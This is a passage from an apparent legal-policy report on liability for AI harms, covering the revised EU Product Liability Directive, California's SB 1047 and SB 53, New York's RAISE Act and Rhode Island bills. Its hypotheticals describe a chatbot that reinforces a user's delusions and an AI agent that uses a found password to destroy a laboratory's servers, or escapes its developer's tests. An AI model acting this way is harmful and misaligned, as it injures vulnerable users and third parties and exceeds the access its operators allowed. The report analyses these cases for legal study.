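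It is unclear how much this defence will protect frontier developers. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and testing can reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody can explain. A developer may therefore not be protected just because nobody can fully predict or explain what a large model does. The defence would help little with a familiar fault, such as a model agreeing with whatever the user says, and more with the first accident caused by a new kind of failure, which might also be the most expensive.

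### Who may claim, and for what

Only human beings have a right to compensation under the directive. Others may sue on their behalf, including consumer groups where national law allows it. An insurer that has paid a victim's medical bills may be able to take over the claim.

Claimants can recover only for death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Compensation covers the resulting material losses, such as lost income, and it covers pain and suffering where national law allows. Financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify.

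The directive excludes compensation for property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, but it excludes compensation for data used for work even part of the time. Suppose a defective AI agent wrecks a laptop that a translator uses both for work and at home. She can recover the value of the laptop and, if she has no backup, the cost of restoring her family photographs, but not the cost of restoring her translations.

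There is no minimum amount for any kind of damage, including lost data, and the old €500 threshold for property has gone. Insurance Europe's *Product liability* records that a limit of 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) for personal injury has gone too. Article 15 prevents national laws and contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes the victim.

### Products already on the market

The new rules apply to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction changed the date from 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules.

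This is awkward for AI services, which change all the time. A chatbot launched in 2024 becomes a new product if its maker "substantially" modifies it, through an update or continuous learning. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a change is substantial only if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules, but the recitals support this only for updates that are themselves substantial.

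A developer that replaced the model behind its chatbot in 2027 could therefore argue that it had always planned the change. If it sold the new model separately, under a new name, a court would be more likely to treat it as a new product.

Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Their right normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years after it for injuries that are slow to appear.

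### A chatbot and a psychological injury

Suppose a small company builds a companionship app on a frontier developer's model and launches it in Slovakia in March 2027. A 34-year-old teacher talks to the app every night for four months. He comes to believe that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the app's replies support this belief and give him more reasons for it. A psychiatrist diagnoses a psychotic episode. He loses €9,000 in pay and spends €4,000 on treatment.

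The teacher can claim because he has a medically recognised injury; distress without a diagnosis would not have been enough. The app company might argue that its chatbot supplied information, which is not a product. He could reply that his complaint is about how the software behaved over four months, and that the recital excluding information refers to the contents of files and describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution". His reading seems better, but no court has yet applied these rules.

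To prove a defect, he would argue that people are entitled to expect a companionship app not to encourage the delusions of a user who shows signs of illness. He would ask for records of his conversations, the results of any tests on long conversations, and complaints from other users. If the company disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would presume that the app was defective.

Causation would be harder to prove, because psychosis can have many causes and he may have been unwell before he downloaded the app. The presumption about typical damage rests mainly on similar cases, and there may be few. He would probably have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, and show that the app was a likely cause. The company could seek his medical records. His own fault could reduce the award, though it is hard to see a developing illness as a fault.

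The teacher could also sue the model's developer if the model was defective and made the app defective. Both companies would then be liable for the full €13,000, so he could collect all of it from the developer even if the app company had almost no money. The contract between the two companies could not limit his claim.

The developer's best defence would be that the app's design was to blame. Under Article 11, the maker of a component is not liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product. If the app company had instructed the model always to agree with users and never to suggest seeing a doctor, the developer would probably avoid liability. It would be more likely to be liable if the model had encouraged the user's delusions despite instructions to be careful. The developer's test results would help to settle this, but the user could obtain them under Article 9 only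 if the developer were a defendant, so he would do well to sue both companies from the start.

If the developer had to pay, it could try to recover the money from the app company under national law. The app company might likewise pursue the developer. The directive expressly upholds agreements to waive such claims only where they protect a small software maker, so it is less certain that a frontier developer could make its customers waive their claims against it.

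If the teacher had used the developer's own chatbot, the developer would have been the manufacturer of the finished product and could not have blamed another company's design.

### An AI agent that breaks into a company

If the accident in the earlier example, in which a retailer's AI agent destroyed a medical laboratory's servers, happened in the EU in 2027, the laboratory could not claim under the directive because it is a company. Individuals who lost something in the same accident might be able to claim, even if they had never bought or used the product.

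| Who | Loss | Can they claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Servers and business | No, because it is a company |
| A patient whose lost test results delay her treatment | Her illness gets worse | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused the harm |
| A patient whose records the agent copies | Privacy | No, though data protection law may help |
| A self-employed technician | An instrument he uses only at work | No, because the property is exclusively professional |
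| The same technician | A phone he also uses at home, with family photographs on it | Yes, for the phone and the photographs |
| A receptionist sent home for a month | Wages | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The patient whose illness got worse would have a fairly strong case that the agent was defective. Breaking into a stranger's servers looks like an obvious malfunction in a program meant to reduce a storage bill, so she could ask the court to presume a defect. She would still have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

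Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce what a manufacturer owes, so neither the laboratory's carelessness with its password nor the retailer's careless instructions would reduce the patient's claim against the manufacturers.

She could sue the software company that built the agent, and also the model's developer if the model was a defective component. The developer would argue that the software company had designed an agent that could use any password it found. That defence would fail if the agent's design was reasonable and the model had ignored the limits the design set.

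The result might differ if the agent had escaped from the developer's own tests. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. However, "putting into service" includes the first commercial use in the EU of an unreleased product, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A developer might therefore be liable if its staff in Dublin had used an unreleased agent for ordinary work, but it would have a much better defence if the agent had escaped from a test in California.

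### What the Commission expected it to cost

The European Commission's impact assessment divided the costs of strict product liability into insurance and legal costs. It used the economic output of the industries the directive covers and the number of court cases and compensation claims, and it described the gaps in its data. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board considered a draft in April 2022. Its opinion, *Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), was positive with reservations and required the Commission to revise the assessment. Like the estimates for the AI Liability Directive, these calculations predate ChatGPT and provide little information about frontier developers.

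Others expected costs to rise. cep warned that making claims easier could increase insurance premiums and the prices of some products. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because the rules now cover software and psychological harm. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Frontier developers are often component makers under these rules.

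For a popular chatbot, the cost depends mostly on how often it injures people. Suppose 20 million people in the EU use one, and a defect causes a medically recognised injury to one in every 100,000 of them each year, or 200 people. If half of them receive €60,000 each in compensation, the developer pays €6 million a year. At one injury per 10,000 users, it would pay €60 million, and national law could not cap the total. These numbers are invented, and nobody has enough experience of such claims to estimate real ones. The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030 and report on costs, benefits and the availability of product liability insurance.

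### Which countries are ready

Transposition, the passing of national laws that put the directive into effect, is running late. The law firm Wolf Theiss updated its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers nine member states in central and eastern Europe, as late as 27 November. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German parliament passed its law in October. For the other member states, the table relies on Reed Smith's survey from around August, so some may have made progress since.

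| Position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Passed a law | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Published a draft but had not passed it by the tracker's latest update | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
| Had prepared a draft by about August | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Had taken first steps by about August, without a published draft | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
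| Had made no known public progress by about August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Hungary was the first country to transpose the directive, in December 2025. Austria published its draft only on 23 October 2026 and had not sent a bill to parliament when the tracker's entry was written. The Netherlands had a bill in parliament in the summer and expected to adopt it in the autumn. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, although it is outside the EU.

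A directive binds governments rather than companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on its old law until it passes a new one. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to products released from 9 December, while Slovenia's would apply only to products released after it takes effect. Any delay in Slovenia would therefore leave more products under the old rules.

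This directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, whereas the AI Liability Directive set only a minimum. One exception is the development risk defence, which lets a developer argue that a defect was impossible to discover. Finland will continue not to allow this defence, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

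The Finnish and Swedish proposals may go further than the directive permits. Reed Smith finds that their wording is less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to obtain a presumption. Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed. Poland's draft seems less favourable to claimants than the directive. Wolf Theiss says that under the draft a court "may" treat a defect or causal link as established when proof is excessively difficult, whereas the directive requires the court to presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

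Procedure will also affect what developers pay, especially when one fault causes minor injuries to many people. Consumers can combine their claims in a representative action if there are at least 10 of them in Czechia, 20 in Slovakia or 50 in Austria.

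## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have required companies that train the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's Attorney General could have sued those that did not, whereas the EU measures concerned lawsuits by people whom AI had harmed. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

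The bill changed a great deal before it reached Newsom. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions, and several of the best-known objections fit the text of 3 July better than the enrolled text, the version both houses passed.

### Which models and which harms

The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices, as reasonably estimated by the developer. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would set the computing thresholds, while the dollar figures would stay in the law and rise with inflation.

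No existing model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations in July 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). It put the largest training run so far, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. It estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so the bill's compute and cost tests were then roughly equivalent. As computing got cheaper, a model would have needed more operations to meet the cost test than the compute test. At half the price, it would have needed 2 × 10^26.

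Most of a developer's duties concerned "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

| Kind of critical harm | Minimum size |
|---|---|
| Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties |
| A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| A model with little human oversight does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
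| Other grave harm to public safety and security | Comparable severity |

The bill did not define "mass casualties". The model had to have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it, so the bill also covered misuse by other people. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm done by other software to which the model had not materially contributed.

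### What developers had to do

The bill would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, how those tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when the developer would shut it down. The developer would have had to follow the protocol and publish a copy, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information.

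Before releasing the model, or using it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond those three purposes.

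The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is close to the negligence standard, except that a developer could have breached it before anyone was hurt. A catastrophe would not by itself have proved a breach. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have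 given courts a benchmark in an industry with few settled standards, though a low one if every developer's protocol was weak.

### Who could sue, and for what

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching these safety duties. The bill gave victims no cause of action. It gave a private claim only to employees, who could ask a court for an injunction if their employer silenced or punished them for reporting safety problems to the state.

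| What the Attorney General could seek | When | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | The violation happened in 2026 or later, and it caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, 30 percent for a later one |
| Injunction or declaration | Any violation | None |
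| Damages | Any violation, though someone must have lost something | None |
| Punitive damages | The developer acted with malice, oppression or fraud, under California's general rule | None stated |

Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund. It is less clear who would have received the damages. An earlier version referred to damages "to persons aggrieved", but legislators had struck out that wording by July, and the enrolled text only allowed the Attorney General to "recover" damages. A court might have read this as letting the state collect compensation on behalf of victims, or it might have limited the state to its own losses, such as the cost of an emergency response.

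Under the enrolled text, a developer's own violation had to cause harm for a penalty to apply. That harm could be much smaller than a critical harm, because the bill set no minimum for property damage. The penalty was not limited to models under the developer's direct control. The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reported that the Attorney General could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm, which sounds like strict liability because it leaves out the violation.

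The bill would also have voided contracts that made customers pay for the developer's violations in exchange for access to the model. A court could have made a developer's affiliates pay as well if the group had structured itself to avoid liability unreasonably and this would frustrate recovery. These rules would have applied only to liability under the bill, so a developer could still have used contracts to pass on the cost of ordinary negligence claims.

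### What the penalty could have come to

The maximum penalty depended on one number, the market price of the computing power used to train the model:

maximum penalty = 10% × training compute cost (first violation)

maximum penalty = 30% × training compute cost (each later violation)

| Cost of computing power for training | First violation | Each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
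| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The cost calculation used average cloud prices at the time of training, even if a developer owned its chips and had paid less. It excluded salaries and data.

The bill capped penalties for related violations by auditors and operators of computing clusters at $10 million, but set no overall cap for developers. Three violations involving a $1 billion model could therefore have cost a developer up to $700 million. The bill did not specify whether one accident could involve several violations, or whether a breach involving a company's next model would count as a later violation.

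The penalty would have been small compared with the damage from a catastrophe. If a model that cost $100 million to train had caused $500 million of damage, the bill's minimum for a catastrophe, the developer would have owed at most $10 million for a first violation, or 2 percent of the loss. Most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages, which had no cap.

For smaller accidents, the penalty could exceed the loss. In the earlier example, a retailer's AI agent destroyed $40 million worth of a medical laboratory's servers. Suppose the underlying model had cost $1 billion to train, and the developer had skipped a test in its own protocol that would have revealed the model's tendency to use any password it found. Although the damage was far below $500 million, skipping the test would have breached the developer's duty to follow its protocol and led to property damage. The Attorney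 General could have sought a penalty of up to $100 million, but the laboratory would have had no right to any of it.

SB 1047 might have applied even if the agent had escaped from the developer's own tests, unlike the revised EU Product Liability Directive. The bill's duties on security and the protocol began before training, so the Attorney General could have sued over an unreleased model.

### What the bill left to ordinary tort law

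The laboratory could still have sued for negligence. The bill's duties were additional to those under other laws and did not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), cited section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Victims' claims would still have fallen under that rule. A victim and the Attorney General could both have sued a developer over the same accident, and following its protocol would not have given the developer a safe harbour in either case.

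The bill gave victims no new claim, but it might well have helped them with existing ones. A victim's lawyer could have read the protocol and the published part of the audit report before deciding whether to sue. The developer would have had to keep its test records until five years after the model stopped being available, so they would have existed when the lawyer asked for them. A breach of the bill's duties could also have counted as evidence of negligence. For a victim who didn't know what the developer had tested, this help could have been more valuable than the bill's penalties, but nobody seems to have estimated how much it would have added to developers' costs.

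### How the August amendments changed it

The text of 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), relied much more on enforcement before any harm. These are the main differences:

| | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
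| Civil penalties | Any violation from 2026 | Only if the violation caused harm or was an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunctions | Only if the model had caused harm or was an imminent threat; could include deleting it | Any violation; deletion not mentioned |
| Annual compliance document | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no mention of perjury |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The Government Operations Agency, with a new board to approve its thresholds |
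| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the new division | Redacted copy published and sent to the Attorney General |

Under the July text, a developer with an inadequate protocol could have owed 10 percent of its training cost even if its model had never hurt anyone. Under the enrolled text, that developer would have been penalized only if the inadequacy led to harm or an imminent threat.

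Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for a change of this kind in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the amendments it proposed. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than prescribe what went into their safety protocols. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. It said a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong rules.

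This is a reasonable argument against detailed rules, but liability after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent for a company that could not pay for the damage, a problem Shavell described. Anthropic still proposed keeping some enforcement before harm occurs, against companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as about halfway between its own version and the original. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury and a section requiring uniform public prices for models and computing power. They also made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care. The legislature rejected other requests, for example by keeping the rules on identifying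 cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

Anthropic now thought that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm had occurred. It called this power substantially narrower than the earlier power to enforce before harm. Enforcement as a whole had narrowed, because the bill no longer allowed penalties without harm, but injunctions had become easier to get. The July version let a court grant one only over a model that had already caused harm or was an imminent threat. The enrolled text applied that condition to penalties instead. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to make a developer fix an inadequate protocol before anything went wrong, which partly answers the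 objection about companies that cannot pay.

Anthropic was harsher about SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53, the disclosure law that followed. It referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the earlier effort.

The amendments did not satisfy House Science Committee Democrats (2024). They had written to Newsom with serious concerns on 15 August, and four days later they told the Assembly's speaker that the bill had improved but that "substantial problems" remained in its basic design.

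### The dispute over liability

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed case against the bill's liability rules. Wiener had argued in a 1 July letter to the firm that start-ups would face no new liability because the bill exempted models costing less than $100 million to train and because developers were already liable under existing law. In a reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed both points. Its objections were to the July text, so some no longer applied by the end of August.

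The firm noted that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing power for a single model, which is usually only part of what a company raises. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that figure applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no covered model existed yet.

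It also argued that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. This was wrong about who had to comply, even under the July text, because the safety duties fell on the "developer", meaning the company that had trained the model or fine-tuned it above the threshold. A start-up that adapted someone else's model for a few thousand dollars was not a developer. But the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so a start-up might eventually have crossed the threshold cheaply as the price of computing fell. The $10 million minimum added in August closed this gap.

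The firm's prediction that the bill would cover more companies over time was more convincing. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, while the $100 million threshold would rise only with inflation. The firm also warned that start-ups building on a covered model might suddenly lose access if a court shut it down. The bill would have increased that risk, although start-ups that depend on another company's model already face a similar one.

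Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill favoured closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, over open ones, which anyone can download. In July this objection was partly that the bill required developers to be able to shut down their covered models, and a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The August amendments limited the requirement to models and copies that the developer controlled.

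The duty of care was a more lasting problem for open models. It extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies modified by other people, and the protocol had to account for someone removing the safeguards. A closed developer can monitor how customers use its model and cut them off, but an open developer has to take all its precautions before release. If its safeguards were easy to remove, reasonable care might have meant not releasing the model. The opponents were right about this, at least for the few companies able to spend $100 million on a model they meant to give away. The difference may still have been fair, since a release that can't be reversed may be riskier.

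As drafted in August, the enrolled text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap modifications a criminal would be most likely to make, which might have helped open developers. The exclusion looks like a mistake, because the protocol had to cover modifications of every kind. The Attorney General could also have argued that the original model had still materially enabled the harm.

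The argument about open models is related to a broader one about whether a developer should be liable when someone else misuses its model to commit a crime. Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already punishes people who make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker and give a developer little reason to make an attack harder. Anthropic compared AI with a laptop. A court would rightly refuse to hold a laptop's maker responsible for a terrorist attack planned on it, because the maker could not have prevented that use. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it should have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The comparison works best for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where nobody else can retrain it.

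The text mostly followed Anthropic's reasoning but was inconsistent about causation. The duty of care covered harm that a model "materially" enabled, while the penalty clause required a violation that "causes" death, injury or damage. If extremists had used a covered model to disable a city's water supply and people had died, a developer that had ignored test results showing the model would help with such attacks could have argued that the extremists caused the deaths. It would probably have lost, because the duty it had broken existed to prevent this kind of misuse.

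The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill added anything to existing negligence law. Anthropic said it mostly strengthened and clarified that law, while Andreessen Horowitz called it a new legal regime. The firm argued that developers' existing liability was limited because most software use is governed by contracts, and cited a California Supreme Court decision that bars some negligence claims for purely financial loss out of deference to a contract. That argument is weak here because the bill was mainly about deaths and physical damage, and most people harmed in a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer.

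Even so, the firm was right that the bill created new liability. Negligence law does not let the state seek penalties based on training costs, and it gives the state no general power to sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan. Wiener also had a point. A developer that took reasonable care would not have owed a penalty merely because its model had caused harm, and victims would have sued under the same law as before. The bill mainly added a well-funded public plaintiff and duties that this plaintiff could enforce. Anthropic's description is less accurate than it first seems, because the factors for judging reasonable care applied to the developer's duties under the bill. A court hearing a victim's claim could have used those factors, but it did not have to.

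Supporters thought the bill was fairly mild. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it the "best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". For a company that already had a safety policy, "light-touch" seems a fair description of the liability rules, but less so of the yearly audits and signed statements. Andreessen Horowitz complained that these obligations would be hardest on companies without large legal departments. That is plausible, but any company bound by them would have spent more than $100 million on a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one.

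### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. FastDemocracy's page of the same name lists the 48 Assembly members who voted in favour.

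Other accounts of the Assembly vote differ. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, released by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the vote, gave it as 49 to 15, while Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave it as 41 to 9. Engadget's figure may be from before voting finished, since 41 is a bare majority of the Assembly's 80 seats. All of these counts are below the 54 votes, two-thirds of the members, needed to override a veto.

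In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Its requirements also did not depend on whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that could keep up with the technology.

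Newsom's complaint about basic functions is partly fair. A developer that used a covered model only to summarise emails would still have needed a protocol and a yearly audit. But the precautions considered reasonable would have depended on the risk, and a model that can summarise emails may also be able to help with a cyberattack. His point about smaller models is at least as good a reason for a wider bill as for a veto.

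Newsom did not give liability as a reason for the veto, and he did not object to the bill's duty of care, the Attorney General's lawsuits, the penalties or the damages. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security. Nothing in his veto message suggests that he thought developers would have paid too much, though opponents had spent months attacking the bill's liability rules and may have influenced him in ways he did not mention.

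CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). The state planned to convene experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to help it develop "workable guardrails".

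## 2025 to 2026: what US states passed and rejected after SB 1047

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, also written by Wiener. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and the state can seek a modest penalty if they do not follow them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Most bills that would have made developers compensate victims made much less progress, as did bills that would have shielded developers from paying.

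### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

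A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A developer violates the law by failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework, but not by causing a catastrophe. The duty of care at the centre of SB 1047 remains only in the preamble, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

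New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a similar path. The bill introduced in March 2025 tied fines to a company's headcount and its spending on computing power. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that this punished the resources AI research needs. The version that passed in June used fixed amounts instead. Under that version, the state's attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

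Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed what City & State New York (2025) called a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act. Legislators at first refused, then settled after winning some changes. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the act in December 2025, and in 2026 legislators replaced its text with a version much closer to California's law.

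| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty in earlier versions | $10 million | $10 million, or $30 million for later violations |
| Highest penalty in the final law | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
| Who can be penalised | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same, though the June 2025 version looked at computing costs instead |
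| Outside audits | Removed | Removed |
| Whistleblower protection | Narrowed to employees who work on safety risks | Removed |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

SB 53 lost most of these provisions in its last few weeks. The San Francisco Public Press traces the changes to amendments on 29 August and 5 September 2025. The 5 September amendments also required developers to report the theft of a model only if it led to death or injury. One change broadened the bill by lowering the number of casualties that makes a risk catastrophic from 100 to 50.

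There was a respectable argument for moving towards disclosure: if nobody yet knows which precautions work, it makes sense to collect evidence before setting standards. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto strongly emphasized transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. But this does not explain the removal of the audits, which the San Francisco Public Press counts among the report's top recommendations. Industry pressure is a more likely reason, although Wiener's office said it could not answer questions about who had asked for each edit.

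### What a $1 million cap does

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The SB 53 penalty is for breaking the disclosure rules. Victims' families could still sue for negligence, as the law expressly preserves their existing remedies. One disaster could also involve several violations, and the law sets no overall cap. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which it gets by dividing $1 million by 50 casualties, is therefore misleading.

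SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because its penalties do not depend on harm or an imminent threat. A developer can owe $1 million for failing to publish the documents the law requires, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Public embarrassment would probably do the company more harm than the fine, and may be the main sanction.

Under the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train a frontier model without being subject to California's penalty clause, which applies only to large frontier developers. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. By Shavell's reasoning about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, ordinary liability deters this kind of company least.

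In the earlier example, where a retailer's AI agent destroyed $40 million worth of a medical laboratory's servers, SB 53 would have done little. The developer would probably not have to report the incident, because the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. The Attorney General could seek a penalty only if the developer had broken its own framework, and the laboratory would receive none of the money. As with SB 1047's protocols, the published framework could still help the laboratory in a negligence suit, especially if the developer had promised to test how its agents handle passwords but had not done so.

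That also gives developers an incentive to promise less. A vague framework is hard to violate and gives a victim's lawyer little to quote. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) objects that several developers already publish commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that a company "may" seek outside experts' views.

### Rhode Island's strict-liability bills

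In January 2025, before SB 53 had taken shape, three Rhode Island representatives introduced a bill to make frontier developers strictly liable to the people their models injure. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) borrowed SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. A developer would have had to pay, however careful it had been, if:

- the injured person was not a user of the model;
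- the model had done something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it; and
- neither the user nor any company that had modified the model had intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The developer would have avoided liability if it could show that the model had met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job. Liability was strict only in the sense that the developer's own care would not have been a defense. This closely resembles the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer hired, trained and supervised that employee well.

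Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply to a program. The bill therefore required courts to presume that a model had whatever state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. Developers could rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no minds.

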